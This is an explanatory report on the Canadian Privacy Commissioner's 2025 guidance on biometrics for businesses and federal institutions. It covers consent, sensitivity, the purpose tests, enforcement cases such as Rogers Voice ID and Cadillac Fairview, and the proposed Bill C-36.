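# The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's guidance on biometrics for businesses and federal institutions

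## What the guidance is and what legal force it has

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal privacy regulator, published its *Guidance for processing biometrics* on 11 August 2025. The guidance consists of two documents on how federal privacy laws apply to face recognition, voiceprints, fingerprints and similar techniques. One is for businesses, and the other is for federal institutions, meaning departments and agencies such as the border service and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The technical explanation is nearly identical in both, but the instructions differ, mostly because businesses and federal institutions are subject to different privacy laws.

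### How a biometric system works

A biometric system starts with a sample, which is an unprocessed recording, such as a photograph of a face or audio of a voice. Someone uploads the sample, or software captures it automatically, as when a program logs how a user types. The system then extracts characteristics from the sample by converting them into measurements, which it usually puts into a set format called a template. A face template might be a string of numbers describing the face's geometry. A voice template is usually called a voiceprint.

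The OPC uses the term "biometric information" only for the extracted data. A photograph in a staff directory is personal information, but it is not necessarily biometric information until a system measures the face in it.

To recognize a person, the system compares a new template (the "probe") with one or more reference templates made when people enrolled. It estimates the probability that two templates come from the same person, and treats the match as confirmed if that probability meets a threshold. The system's operator has to set this threshold, and raising it lets fewer strangers through but turns away more of the people the system should accept.

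In verification, which the OPC's 2023 drafts called "authentication", the system compares the probe with a single template to check that both belong to the same person. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner's face, and the telecommunications company Rogers did it with the voices of account holders who called its support line. In identification, the system compares the probe with many templates to find out who someone is. For example, a shop may check a face on camera against a list of suspected thieves, or a call centre may check an unknown voice against the voiceprints of known fraudsters. In classification, which the drafts called "categorization", the system estimates an attribute, such as the age of someone in front of a camera or on the phone, rather than identifying the person.

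Verification and identification differ partly in how many comparisons they make. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. Verification makes one comparison, so a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing. Identification searches through N templates, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N if the errors are independent, or about 63% for a database of 100,000 people. This hypothetical example shows why the OPC warns that a low error rate can still cause significant problems in a large system.

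### The two laws, and who falls outside them

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for businesses, covers personal information that an organization collects, uses or discloses in the course of commercial activity. A schedule to the Act sets out ten principles that businesses must follow, on matters such as consent, accuracy and safeguards, and the OPC arranges most of the business document around them. The most important is consent, which a business needs, with limited exceptions, before it collects, uses or discloses anyone's personal information.

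Federal institutions are subject to the Privacy Act, which allows them to collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of their programs or activities. A person's consent cannot make up for a lack of legal authority. Institutions must also follow directives from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. The OPC bases many of its instructions on one of these, the Directive on Privacy Practices. Treasury Board policy can be stricter than the Act; for example, the Directive limits collection to what is demonstrably necessary.

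Many organizations that might use biometrics are subject to neither PIPEDA nor the Privacy Act. Provincial statutes govern provincial ministries, municipalities, public schools and local police forces. The OPC and its provincial and territorial counterparts issued separate joint guidance for police on face recognition. PIPEDA does not cover the non-commercial activities of charities and political parties. It covers employee records only at federally regulated employers, such as banks, airlines and telecommunications companies, so it does not apply to a fingerprint clock that a supermarket uses for its staff. Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have their own private-sector privacy laws, which apply instead of PIPEDA to most business within those provinces.

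Quebec has gone furthest in regulating biometrics by law. The OPC's guidance notes that the province requires organizations to report processes involving biometric information to its privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec. Under Quebec's information technology statute, an organization must tell the regulator before it uses biometrics to verify or confirm someone's identity, and must report a biometric database at least 60 days before putting it into service. PIPEDA has no such requirement, so a business elsewhere in Canada can start using a face recognition system without telling any regulator, and the OPC may first learn of it from a complaint. The nearest federal rule, subsection 9(4) of the Privacy Act, applies only to federal institutions. They must notify the OPC when they use biometric information in a way that is consistent with its original purpose but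 missing from the published description of their records.

### From the 2011 guidance to the 2025 texts

The OPC's previous guidance on biometrics dated from 2011. On 11 October 2023, the OPC released two drafts and asked for comments in a notice titled *Privacy Commissioner seeks input on draft biometrics guidance documents* (2023). Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, said in the notice that biometrics were coming up more often in the OPC's investigations. He mentioned police use of face recognition and a telecommunications company that had not obtained consent for its voiceprint program. The OPC later extended the deadline for comments from 12 January 2024 to 16 February. It published the final texts almost eighteen months after the new deadline.

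The OPC's August 2025 release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada publishes guidance on biometrics* (2025), dates the consultation from November 2023, but the 2023 notice and the OPC's consultation page, *Biometrics consultation* (2023), give its opening date as 11 October 2023.

The OPC received 34 written submissions and met with 31 organizations. Participants included academics, civil society groups, businesses, legal associations, public institutions and members of the public. According to its 2025 release, the OPC then clarified key terms, including "sensitive information", brought the text closer to what the law requires, and made the technical explanations more specific. It adjusted the passages on consent and acceptable purposes in the guidance for businesses. In the guidance for federal institutions, it put more emphasis on lawful authority and reorganized the advice on assessing impacts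 and risks. The OPC does not attribute any of these changes to a particular participant.

Outsiders also cannot easily determine who said what. The OPC told participants that it would not post their feedback and that any summary it published would not name the sources of comments. Without filing an access to information request, readers can see only the submissions that participants chose to publish, a small and self-selected sample of the 34.

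Three of the published ones matter here. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a data policy think tank funded by its member companies, and it argues on behalf of large businesses that use personal data. Citizen Lab is a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital surveillance and its effects on human rights. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) is a coalition of Canadian organizations, formed after the September 2001 attacks, that tracks how national security and anti-terrorism measures affect civil liberties.

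### What "must" and "should" mean

The guidance has no legal force of its own. It explains how the OPC interprets the two Acts, which impose the legal duties. A business that departs from the guidance breaks the law only if PIPEDA itself contains the rule it failed to follow. The OPC also warns that the guidance covers only some of the main considerations, so a business could follow all of it and still breach another obligation.

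The OPC sorts most of its instructions under the headings "You Must" and "You Should". It defines neither, but "must" appears to mark what the OPC takes the law or binding policy to require, and "should" appears to mark good practice. In the part of the business document on limiting collection, for example, the OPC tells a business that it must use as few biometric characteristics as its purpose allows, which follows from PIPEDA's principle that an organization may collect only what it needs. The "should" list covers design choices, such as preferring verification to identification or keeping the template on the customer's own phone instead of in a central database. The OPC mostly drops the two headings in the parts on acceptable purposes and lawful authority, so a reader has to use the verbs to tell requirements from recommendations.

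PIPEDA's schedule of principles also uses "should", which under section 5 of the Act indicates a recommendation and imposes no obligation. The guidance can therefore present as a requirement something the statute only recommends. For example, the OPC writes that a business must permanently destroy biometric information once it no longer needs it, but the schedule's sentence on destroying information uses "should". A business could cite that wording to contest the OPC's "must", but its argument would probably be weak, because keeping information longer than its purpose requires would still breach the schedule's limit on retention, which uses "shall".

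The "must" and "should" headings also do not rank measures by importance. Training staff who handle biometric information is a "must" for businesses and a "should" for federal institutions, while restricting which employees can access that information is a "should" for businesses and a "must" for federal institutions. The OPC surely did not think that a bank's database needs looser access controls than a department's. The access controls probably differ because the Treasury Board's directive explicitly requires monitoring and documenting access, whereas PIPEDA imposes a general duty to use safeguards that suit the sensitivity of the information.

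A business that thinks the OPC has misread the law can continue its practices. The OPC can then investigate, after a complaint or on its own initiative, and can compel evidence. It sets out its conclusions in a report of findings, usually with recommendations. Under PIPEDA, it cannot fine a business or order it to comply. It can negotiate a compliance agreement or apply to the Federal Court, but if someone else brought the complaint, it needs the complainant's consent to apply. The court hears the case afresh and owes the OPC's report no deference. It can award damages and order the business to change its practices.

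Clearview AI built a face recognition database from images it had collected online. The OPC investigated the company jointly with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and in 2021 all four concluded that it had broken the law. Clearview declined to follow their recommendations. The three provincial regulators then issued binding orders, which the OPC had no power to do.

### Bill C-36

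Much of this may change for businesses. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for artificial intelligence, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, which would enact a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The bill would repeal Part 1 of PIPEDA, the part on privacy, as the lawyer Gratton explains in *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)*. It is the government's third attempt, after Bill C-11 of 2020 and Bill C-27 of 2022 died in Parliament.

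According to the law firm Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), the new Act would codify PIPEDA's principles and would still rest on consent. *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), by the law firm Hicks Morley, describes the Act as covering information that organizations handle in commercial activities, plus some information about employees. This scope is similar to PIPEDA's, so most organizations that PIPEDA doesn't cover would also fall outside the new Act.

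Bill C-36 would create a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, to take over enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the OPC (Gowling WLG, 2026). It would also enforce the online safety rules in a companion bill, C-34, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Experts disagree about the plan, as Global News reported in *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. The advocacy group OpenMedia, in its campaign *Fix Bill C-36*, welcomes the bill's stronger rights but objects that cabinet would appoint the Commission and that it would report to the minister whose job includes attracting AI investment. The OPC, by contrast, is independent of the government of the day. OpenMedia's tone reflects its aim of winning signatures, but its objection about independence does not depend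 on that tone.

Bill C-36 has two levels of penalty. The lower one is up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). The higher one is up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) by Parliament Audit, a civic project that follows votes in Parliament. Bill C-27 had the same figures, with the lower pair capping administrative penalties and the higher pair capping fines for offences prosecuted in court. If C-36 keeps that division, most disputes about biometrics would fall under the lower cap. Even that cap would be a large change, because the regulator cannot fine anyone under the current law.

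None of this is close to taking effect. On 25 August 2026 the Parliament of Canada (2026) listed the bill at second reading in the House of Commons, when members debate its principle, with no activity recorded at that stage. The Department of Justice had tabled its assessment of the bill against the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, *Bill C-36* (2026), on 19 August, as the law requires for every government bill. On 26 October, in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counted privacy reform among the digital bills under debate. On 1 December he told a parliamentary committee that the Commission did not yet exist (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). Parliament Audit estimates that the new privacy law will probably take effect in about 2030.

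Until then, PIPEDA and the OPC's interpretation of it apply. It is unclear what would happen to the business guidance afterwards. Much of its reasoning could survive, because the new Act would keep much of PIPEDA, but the section numbers and principles that the OPC cites would belong to a repealed law, and a different regulator would decide whether to adopt, rewrite or drop the text. The guidance for federal institutions has a less uncertain future because it is based on the Privacy Act, which Bill C-36 would not replace.

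## When biometric information is sensitive and when its use is acceptable

Sensitive information generally needs express consent and stronger protection. In 2023 the OPC treated all biometric information as sensitive. By 2025 it had narrowed this to biometric information that can single a person out, plus any other biometric information that the circumstances make sensitive. A business must also have an acceptable purpose, which the OPC assesses with a separate test. The OPC relaxed that test as well.

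### What counts as biometric information

The OPC's *Draft Guidance for processing biometrics – for organizations* (2023) defined "biometrics" as the quantification of human characteristics into measurable terms. It also used "biometric data" and "biometric information" without defining either. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024) objected that businesses could not tell whether ordinary photographs, video and audio recordings counted. It wanted the OPC to exclude them and to reserve stricter rules for systems intended to identify people. In *Citizen Lab submission to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Robertson and Arroyo (2024) asked the OPC to state explicitly that biometric data is personal information, and to keep covering systems that sort people without identifying them.

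The OPC's final definition covers only the measurements that a system extracts from a sample. A system can't compare the face in a photograph with another face until software has measured it. A shop with security footage therefore starts collecting biometric information only when it runs face recognition software on the recordings.

This largely meets CIPL's request about photographs, although the OPC says only that they are "not necessarily" biometric information, which is weaker than excluding them. The OPC also added that biometric information is generally personal information, as Citizen Lab had asked. It did not limit the definition to identification, although the Canadian Marketing Association's *Submission to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2024) had also asked for that limit, citing Quebec and the United Kingdom. Software that only estimates a customer's age from facial measurements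 still processes biometric information under the final text, but that information may not be sensitive.

### The sensitivity rule

The OPC's draft described all biometrics as sensitive and some as highly sensitive. It treated face recognition as more sensitive than palm-vein scanning, because palm veins cannot be scanned passively and are harder to use for linking records of a person's activities. The more sensitive the information, the stronger the justification a business might need.

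Several industry and legal groups disputed the starting point. In its *Response to the OPC's Draft Guidance for Processing Biometrics* (2024), the digital advertising association IAB Canada gave the example of typing patterns that help detect fraud. The Canadian Bar Association's privacy section argued in *New draft guidance on biometric technologies (OPC)* (2024) that the risk depends on how organizations use or may use the information, not only on its biometric nature.

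The final rule has two parts. Biometric information that can uniquely identify someone is always sensitive, because it is stable, hard to change and bound up with the person's identity. Other biometric information, such as eye colour or very general patterns of behaviour, is sensitive only in some circumstances. The OPC tells businesses to treat biometric information as sensitive in general if:

- they combine it, or could readily combine it, with other information that would let it uniquely identify someone;
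- its misuse could pose a high risk of harm; or
- it could reveal other sensitive information, as when a fitness tracker's readings point to a medical condition.

The OPC's rule depends on whether the information can uniquely identify someone, regardless of how the business intends to use it. CIPL and the marketing association had wanted the rule to depend on intended use, and the association pointed out that UK law adds protections only when an organization uses biometric data to uniquely identify someone. Under the OPC's rule, a company that measures faces only to count visitors may hold sensitive information if those measurements could also distinguish one visitor from the others.

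Deleting measurements quickly does not necessarily make them less sensitive. The Canadian Marketing Association wanted lower standards for data analysed in real time and never stored, such as the data behind digital billboards that estimate a viewer's age to choose an advertisement. The OPC's final text, however, gives the example of a face detection system that may assign a unique string of numbers to each face in an image. Those numbers can be sensitive even if the system deletes them within milliseconds. A billboard's operator therefore has to know how the software estimates age. The information is probably sensitive if the software computes a unique representation of each face, but it may not be if the software registers only general features.

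The item about combining information could be very broad. An age estimate alone doesn't identify anyone, but a shop that stores it in a named customer's loyalty account has combined it with identifying information. The OPC probably didn't mean to make every such record sensitive, since that would nearly eliminate the exception, but it doesn't say where the limit is.

Citizen Lab had asked for more attention to what makes biometric data sensitive, and the OPC's final text covers some of its points. The OPC now gives the permanence of bodily characteristics as part of the reason for its main rule. The introduction also lists what biometric information can reveal, including health, race, disability, gender and biological family relationships, in wording close to Robertson and Arroyo's. They had also raised effects on families and communities, citing research that a genetic database covering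 2% of a population can provide a third-cousin match for nearly anyone in that population. The OPC's discussion of sensitivity does not address harm on that scale. It also omits their point that biometric programs can exclude people who cannot give a usable fingerprint or face scan.

Bill C-36 would put a similar rule into law. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*, the bill defines sensitive information as information in which, "taking into account the circumstances", a person has a heightened expectation of privacy. Its examples include "biometric information capable of uniquely identifying an individual", which also depends on capability, not intent. Other biometric information could still qualify, either because it comes under another item on the list, as measurements that reveal ethnic origin would, or because the list is not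 exhaustive.

The OPC's rule may be more absolute than the bill's. The OPC treats uniquely identifying information as sensitive regardless of context, whereas the bill's definition begins with the circumstances, and a business might argue that these can outweigh the list. The bill also seems to leave "biometric information" undefined, so someone would still have to decide whether a photograph counts. The lawyer Guilmain told Canadian Lawyer, in *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul*, that the bill mentions biometrics only once.

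### The TELUS voiceprint case

The purpose test for businesses comes from subsection 5(3) of PIPEDA, which allows a business to handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would find appropriate in the circumstances. The courts worked out how this test applies to biometrics in a dispute at Telus, a telecommunications company.

In 2003 Telus introduced a system that let field employees operate its internal network by speaking into any telephone. The system checked each caller's voice against a voiceprint recorded at enrolment. Three employees refused to enrol, and a fourth, who said he was coerced into enrolling, later withdrew his consent. All four complained to the OPC, which sided with Telus in 2004. According to the OPC's finding, Telus had concluded that the system offered the highest level of protection against unauthorized access to customer data.

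In *Turner v. Telus* (2005), the Federal Court dismissed the employees' case. In *Wansink v. Telus Communications Inc* (2007), the Federal Court of Appeal fully endorsed the judge's reasoning on the question of purpose. The judge had considered how sensitive voiceprints were, how well Telus protected them, whether it had a bona fide (genuine) business interest and whether voiceprints served that interest effectively. He had also compared them with other methods of achieving the same security "at comparable cost and with comparable operational benefits", and weighed the loss of privacy against the gains. The appeal court agreed that judges should assess the circumstances as they exist, and should test new uses of the technology only when they are real.

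Unlike him, the court held that Telus needed consent. But it also held that nobody could create a voiceprint in this system without the employee's knowledge and participation. The evidence about threatened discipline was too vague for the court to find that Telus had failed to meet its duty.

The case is hard to reconcile with the OPC's current view of sensitivity. The court placed voice characteristics toward the lower end of the privacy spectrum and agreed with the OPC's 2004 conclusion that a voiceprint used solely for one-to-one checks seemed "fairly benign". Under the 2025 guidance, a voiceprint that can uniquely identify its owner is sensitive in any context. A business could cite the case against that rule, and courts would have to take the argument seriously. But the 2007 conclusion rested on evidence about a single system, which Telus had shown could use voiceprints only for authentication.

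### The four steps for a business

The OPC's *Guidance on inappropriate data practices*, which applies to all personal information, lists five factors from the Telus litigation, starting with sensitivity. The final biometrics guidance covers sensitivity separately and turns the other four factors into steps.

A business must first have a legitimate need, meaning a clearly stated reason connected to a bona fide business interest. Rogers met this requirement because it needed to authenticate callers in an industry that faces serious security threats. Wanting to collect face templates and find a use for them later would not meet the requirement.

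The system must then be effective at meeting that need. The OPC expects the business to be highly confident that the system will work and to have a plan for measuring whether it does. The business should consider whether the method is scientifically valid, how often it makes errors and how easily someone could get around it.

Minimal intrusiveness means that the business looks for a way to reach the same goal without biometrics, at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. If it finds none, it should consider a less sensitive kind of biometric or a smaller role for the technology. This step can lead to a redesign of the program rather than its rejection. In 2010 the OPC concluded that the organization behind the Medical College Admission Test had less invasive ways to prevent exam fraud. The organization agreed to collect less information, keep fingerprint information only in digital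 form and convert it into templates, and the OPC accepted this.

The last consideration is proportionality. Biometrics can affect privacy significantly, so a program must be narrowly designed and its benefits must be "commensurately high". In 2008, the OPC found that taking candidates' fingerprints for a law-school admission test was out of proportion to the benefit, and therefore inappropriate. It found another admission test acceptable after changes, so neither finding is a general ruling on fingerprinting candidates.

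Consent does not make an inappropriate purpose acceptable. In the Clearview AI investigation, the four regulators found that the company's use of online images amounted to mass identification and surveillance. Clearview's purposes were unrelated to why people had posted the images. They would often work to those people's detriment and put them at risk of significant harm, although the vast majority would never be implicated in a crime. Those purposes "cannot be rendered appropriate via consent", according to a passage of the 2021 report quoted in Biometric Update's *Canada's proposed new data privacy rules tackle biometrics bias, illegal training data*.

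The Canadian Marketing Association thinks this is too strict and argues that consumers should always be able to consent to something they consider reasonable, such as a taxi screen that reads a passenger's expression to choose advertisements. The statute contradicts this, because subsection 5(3) refers to what a reasonable person would accept, not what a particular customer accepts. Still, if most passengers knowingly chose such a screen, that would be some evidence that a reasonable person would accept it.

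Good safeguards count in a business's favour, as Telus's security did, but they are not enough on their own. Encrypting a database of faces, for example, does not justify creating it. The OPC tells businesses not to use biometrics if they are uncertain whether the use would be appropriate.

### What changed from the draft

The draft had five criteria: sensitivity, necessity, effectiveness, proportionality and minimal intrusiveness. To meet the necessity criterion, a business had to connect its plans to a "pressing and substantial" goal, a phrase Canadian courts use when deciding whether a government can justify limiting a constitutional right. The final text requires only a bona fide business interest.

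The marketing association had complained that the draft overemphasized necessity, and wanted the OPC to consider whether a purpose was legitimate. The Canadian Bar Association's privacy section called the draft framework "comprehensive, coherent and workable" and said it followed *Turner v. Telus*. The marketing association had the better argument on this point because, although the draft followed the court's general approach, the court's list of factors doesn't include a "pressing and substantial" goal.

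The OPC's changes on cost may matter more in practice. The draft required a business to show that less intrusive means could not achieve its objective, but did not mention the cost of those means. The final text restores the court's qualification that the alternatives must have comparable cost and benefits. At the proportionality step, the business may also count savings and operational benefits, whereas the draft mentioned only gains in effectiveness. Many businesses could rely on these changes, because biometrics are often cheaper than employing someone to check cards.

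The guidance is also less strict about convenience. The OPC previously wrote that a plan to increase convenience or improve customer experience was "likely inappropriate". It now says that businesses should generally not use biometrics solely for their own convenience if more private alternatives are available, and it no longer addresses customers' convenience.

The final guidance omits several of the draft's examples. In the draft, the OPC had said that gyms did not need biometrics to let members in, and that it was disproportionate to use face recognition for general hotel check-in or for stores to indiscriminately extract biometrics from their security video. It had also said that technologies marketed as able to evaluate trustworthiness, identify a person's mental state or infer competencies had no scientific backing. Removing these statements does not make the uses acceptable. A company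 selling software marketed as detecting dishonesty still has to show that it works, though the guidance no longer includes the OPC's statement that such technologies lack scientific backing.

Robertson and Arroyo asked whether the order of the criteria mattered, noting that proportionality came last in the OPC's general guidance. The OPC also put it last in the final text, but still doesn't say whether a business that fails one criterion can stop the assessment there.

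### A gym that wants face-scan entry

Suppose a gym in Ontario, where PIPEDA applies, wants members to open the door by looking at a camera.

Under the draft, the gym would almost certainly have had to give up biometrics. The OPC had used nearly the same example. The gym could have replied that its real aim was to stop people from sharing memberships, but it would then have had to argue that lost fees were a pressing and substantial problem. The draft's example of a substantial problem was the need to protect highly valuable assets or information.

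Under the final text, preventing shared memberships is probably a legitimate need. To show that face scans work, the gym could run a trial and count shared entries before and after. It would also have to deal with members who hold the door open for friends, which a face scan doesn't prevent.

The next step depends on whether the gym has staff. If someone works at the front desk, they can compare members with their account photographs, which is less intrusive and adds little cost. If the gym has no staff overnight, hiring someone would cost far more than a camera, and members can lend each other key fobs. The gym would still have to explain why a code on each member's phone would not be good enough.

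Proportionality would be the hardest step even for the overnight gym, because it would be collecting sensitive information from all its members to recover fees from a few. It could improve its chances by keeping each template on the member's own phone and comparing a face only with that template. The OPC could still reasonably find the benefit too small, even if every member had signed a consent form. But the gym would have an argument to make, which it hardly had in 2023.

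### The test for federal institutions

Federal institutions first consider whether they have legal authority to collect the information. They then apply a similar test to the one for businesses, covering necessity, effectiveness, minimal intrusiveness and proportionality. The necessity step sounds stricter than it does for businesses. An institution should show that its program is necessary for a "specific, legitimate, and defensible objective", explain how biometrics are rationally connected to that program, and record the reasoning in its privacy impact assessment.

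The wording for federal institutions is weaker, however. The OPC "encourages" them to use the test and phrases most of it with "should". The Privacy Act does not require necessity and has no counterpart to PIPEDA's reasonable-person rule. The firmest basis for the necessity step is the limit on collection in section 4.2.9 of the Treasury Board's Directive on Privacy Practices. A few instructions still use "must". For example, an institution must have a clearly established use for the information and cannot collect it for a purpose to be decided later.

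The OPC revised this test in much the same way as the one for businesses. Its *Draft Guidance for processing biometrics – for public institutions* (2023) had the same five criteria and told institutions not to proceed without a "pressing and substantial public interest goal". In the final text, the OPC removed that phrase, an example saying that biometrics are not necessary to assess a job candidate, and another saying that it would be disproportionate to extract biometrics indiscriminately from video of people in a building lobby. The final text also allows institutions to consider cost when they compare alternatives.

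### Outright prohibitions

The OPC's general guidance on PIPEDA lists six "no-go zones", purposes that it considers generally inappropriate. They are:

- uses that break another law;
- profiling that leads to unfair, unethical or discriminatory treatment;
- uses known or likely to cause significant harm;
- publishing personal information in order to charge people for its removal;
- requiring employees' or applicants' social media passwords; and
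- surveillance through a person's own device.

The final biometrics guidance refers businesses to the OPC's no-go zones and specifically mentions those on profiling and significant harm. It states that such purposes are likely to be inappropriate for federal institutions as well.

In the consultation, the OPC asked whether it should define no-go zones specifically for biometrics. ICLMG said it should, for both businesses and public institutions. It wanted to ban real-time surveillance in public spaces, including airports, protests and shopping malls, and all indiscriminate mass surveillance. It also wanted to ban using biometrics to evaluate emotions, determine gender or sexual orientation, or predict the activities of protected groups. The Canadian Marketing Association opposed broad prohibitions because they might block beneficial inventions. The bar association's privacy section was also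 wary of categorical bans because technologies and people's expectations change, but it wanted a clear statement that other laws, such as human rights law, may also apply.

The OPC adopted none of ICLMG's prohibitions as categorical rules. Mass surveillance could still fail the proportionality step, as the Clearview findings suggest, and discriminatory profiling remains a no-go zone. The final text is further from ICLMG's position on emotions than the draft was, because the OPC removed the draft's rejection of claims to identify a person's mental state. The final text also lists predicting someone's gender or level of fatigue from a facial image as ordinary examples of classification. The OPC uses these examples to explain the technology, not to endorse them, but the guidance gives businesses no specific rule against either use.

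## Consent for businesses and legal authority for federal institutions

A business that passes the purpose test still has to get valid consent. For federal institutions, legal authority comes first and consent has a smaller role.

### What a business has to ask and explain

In the draft, the OPC told businesses that they would "almost always" need express consent for biometrics. Under the final text, a business needs express consent, as a general rule, if the information is sensitive. This makes little difference to face recognition or voiceprints, because information that can uniquely identify someone is always sensitive. It matters more for classification, where a business that estimates ages from very general features may now be able to rely on implied consent, which is inferred from what a person does.

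Even then, a business needs express consent under the OPC's general guidelines on consent if people would not reasonably expect the practice, or if it leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. For example, a shopper who doesn't know about a camera is unlikely to expect it to estimate their age.

Consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the person would understand what they are agreeing to, including its purpose and consequences. The OPC says that a business should generally tell people:

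- what type of biometric information it collects;
- why it collects, uses or discloses the information;
- who else receives it; and
- what meaningful risks of significant harm remain after the business has tried to reduce them.

The draft had the same list but said businesses "must" explain these things. It also said a description in a privacy policy would not be enough on its own, whereas the final text says it may not be enough.

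The OPC's hypothetical example of a poor explanation is a support line that tells callers "this call may be recorded for identification purposes" and then collects their voiceprints. Callers learn that they may be recorded, but not that software will measure their voices or who will receive the measurements.

The same problem arises when a customer uploads a profile picture. The customer has agreed to share the picture, but extracting a face template from it is a further collection, so the business must ask for consent to that separately and explicitly. An OPC spokesperson repeated this rule to the Saskatchewan news site paNOW for a story about Rogers stores that screen customers by having them look into a camera or show identification.

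Consent covers only the uses the business explained. A bank that verifies callers by voice would have to get new consent before analysing their voiceprints for signs of illness, unless a legal exception applied. The new purpose would also have to be acceptable. If a business gets biometric information from another company, the OPC advises it to check that every step, from the original collection onward, complied with PIPEDA.

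### Rogers and its callers' voices

Rogers introduced its Voice ID program in 2018. The program used a "passive" system that analysed ordinary conversation in the background, unlike systems that ask people to repeat a passphrase, which at least makes them aware that something is happening. The OPC investigated after a customer complained, and published its conclusions as *Telecommunications firm failed to obtain appropriate consent for voiceprint authentication program* (2022).

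Once a caller had identified an account and reached a representative, the software began "tuning", or building a voiceprint from physical traits, such as the length and shape of the vocal tract, and habits, such as accent and speed. If the account already had a voiceprint, the system compared the two and, if they didn't match, searched a database of people whom Rogers had caught enrolling their own voices on someone else's account. If the account had no voiceprint, the representative was supposed to explain the program and ask for consent before clicking a button to enrol the caller. If the caller declined, the system discarded the new voiceprint and prompted the representative to ask again after 30 or 90 days.

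The OPC accepted the purpose of Rogers's system. Criminals often try to take over phone accounts, which can give them access to a victim's bank and email accounts, and a PIN shows only that the caller knows the number. Rogers believed the system was 99% accurate, based on vendor data and its own anecdotal evidence. The OPC didn't confirm that figure but accepted that the system was likely to be effective.

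Rogers failed to get valid consent for tuning. It relied on an automated message saying that recordings could be used for "quality assurance training, security and identification purposes", and treated staying on the line as agreement. The OPC concluded that tuning itself collected sensitive information, even when Rogers discarded the voiceprint minutes later, so Rogers needed express consent before tuning began.

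Rogers initially argued that implied consent was enough, citing the OPC's 2004 finding about Telus's employee voiceprints. The OPC replied that employees may expect less privacy at work than customers do, and that technology, data breaches and the potential for abuse had changed since 2004. Rogers withdrew the argument, so no court ruled on it in this case.

Rogers enrolled the complainant without her consent because it did not make sure that its staff followed its own policy. She said she had refused on her first call but discovered on the second that she was enrolled. Rogers deleted her voiceprint, then enrolled her again on a third call. The recording of that call showed that the representative had not asked for her consent, and Rogers suggested that the representative might have enrolled her by clicking a button accidentally. Rogers couldn't check the first call because it had already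 deleted the recording. Supervisors reviewed calls only occasionally, and the company had no records of the results.

Rogers also made it hard to leave the program. Its website mentioned opting out only in a list of frequently asked questions. Rogers kept the voiceprints of people who opted out, supposedly for security, and deleted them only if customers made a separate request to its privacy office. Rogers eventually told the OPC that it had never used the retained voiceprints, and the OPC found that the company should have deleted them.

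Rogers agreed to ask for consent through its automated phone system before tuning and to let customers choose between Voice ID and a PIN. It also promised to reconfirm existing customers' consent, delete the voiceprints of people who had opted out, and keep records of whether staff complied.

### Cadillac Fairview and its shoppers' faces

Cadillac Fairview, a large owner of shopping malls, put cameras behind the glass of its touch-screen mall directories. In July 2018, a Reddit user posted a photograph of a directory in Calgary that displayed the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The OPC and the regulators of Alberta and British Columbia investigated and reported their findings in *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020).

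The software ran in 12 malls from 31 May to 31 July 2018. When it detected a face, it held an image for a few milliseconds, converted it into a numerical representation, and estimated the person's gender and which of eight age groups they belonged to. Cadillac Fairview said it kept only anonymous estimates, but the regulators found that its supplier, Mappedin, had kept 5,061,324 numerical representations of faces on a decommissioned server. Mappedin could not explain why, and said the person who wrote the code no longer worked there. The regulators found no evidence that either company had tried to identify anyone.

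Cadillac Fairview argued that it had not collected personal information, except during testing, and that its privacy policy provided any consent it needed. About 2,300 words into the 5,000-word policy, a passage said that some properties had cameras that might help in "predicting demographic information about our visitors". Stickers on the mall doors referred visitors to the policy, but said only that the company recorded video for "safety and security". When investigators asked for the policy at a guest services desk in Toronto, the employee seemed confused and didn't have a copy.

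The regulators concluded that the company should have obtained express consent at the directory before capturing people's faces. They suggested displaying a message when the camera detected a face, and said that people who refused should still be able to use the map. This design involves detecting a face before the person consents, which the regulators apparently considered acceptable as long as the software did not measure the face until the person had consented.

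Cadillac Fairview had already turned the software off, and it deleted the data it did not need to keep for legal reasons. But it disputed the findings and refused to commit to obtaining express consent if it resumed the program.

### People who refuse, and people who commit fraud

PIPEDA allows a business to require consent as a condition of service only if the collection is integral to the product or service. The OPC changed the draft's heading on this point, "Not make biometrics a condition of service", to say that businesses should "consider whether" biometrics are a condition of service, but the legal test is the same. More importantly, the OPC removed a statement that biometrics used as a safeguard are probably not integral because a business can probably offer another way to authenticate people. A bank can now argue more easily that its customers must use voiceprints, although it still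 has to meet the test.

If biometrics are not integral, the business must offer another option, tell people about it and not make it hard to use. The other option also helps people who can't use the system, for example because of a disability. If biometrics are integral, the guidance does not explicitly require an alternative for a disabled customer, though human rights law may.

The right to refuse can defeat the purpose of a system meant to catch cheats. A gym that wants to stop people from sharing memberships would probably have to offer a door code to members who decline face scans, and those who share memberships would choose the code. The gym would then struggle to show that face scans are effective.

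The Canadian Marketing Association wanted consumers' consent to justify more uses, whereas IAB Canada's example of typing patterns that help detect fraud involves people who would never knowingly agree. In the Rogers case, the OPC said that preventing fraud does not remove the need for express consent. It noted that Voice ID was only one of the company's defences and that customers could opt out of it. It did not discuss whether Rogers needed consent to keep fraudsters' voiceprints.

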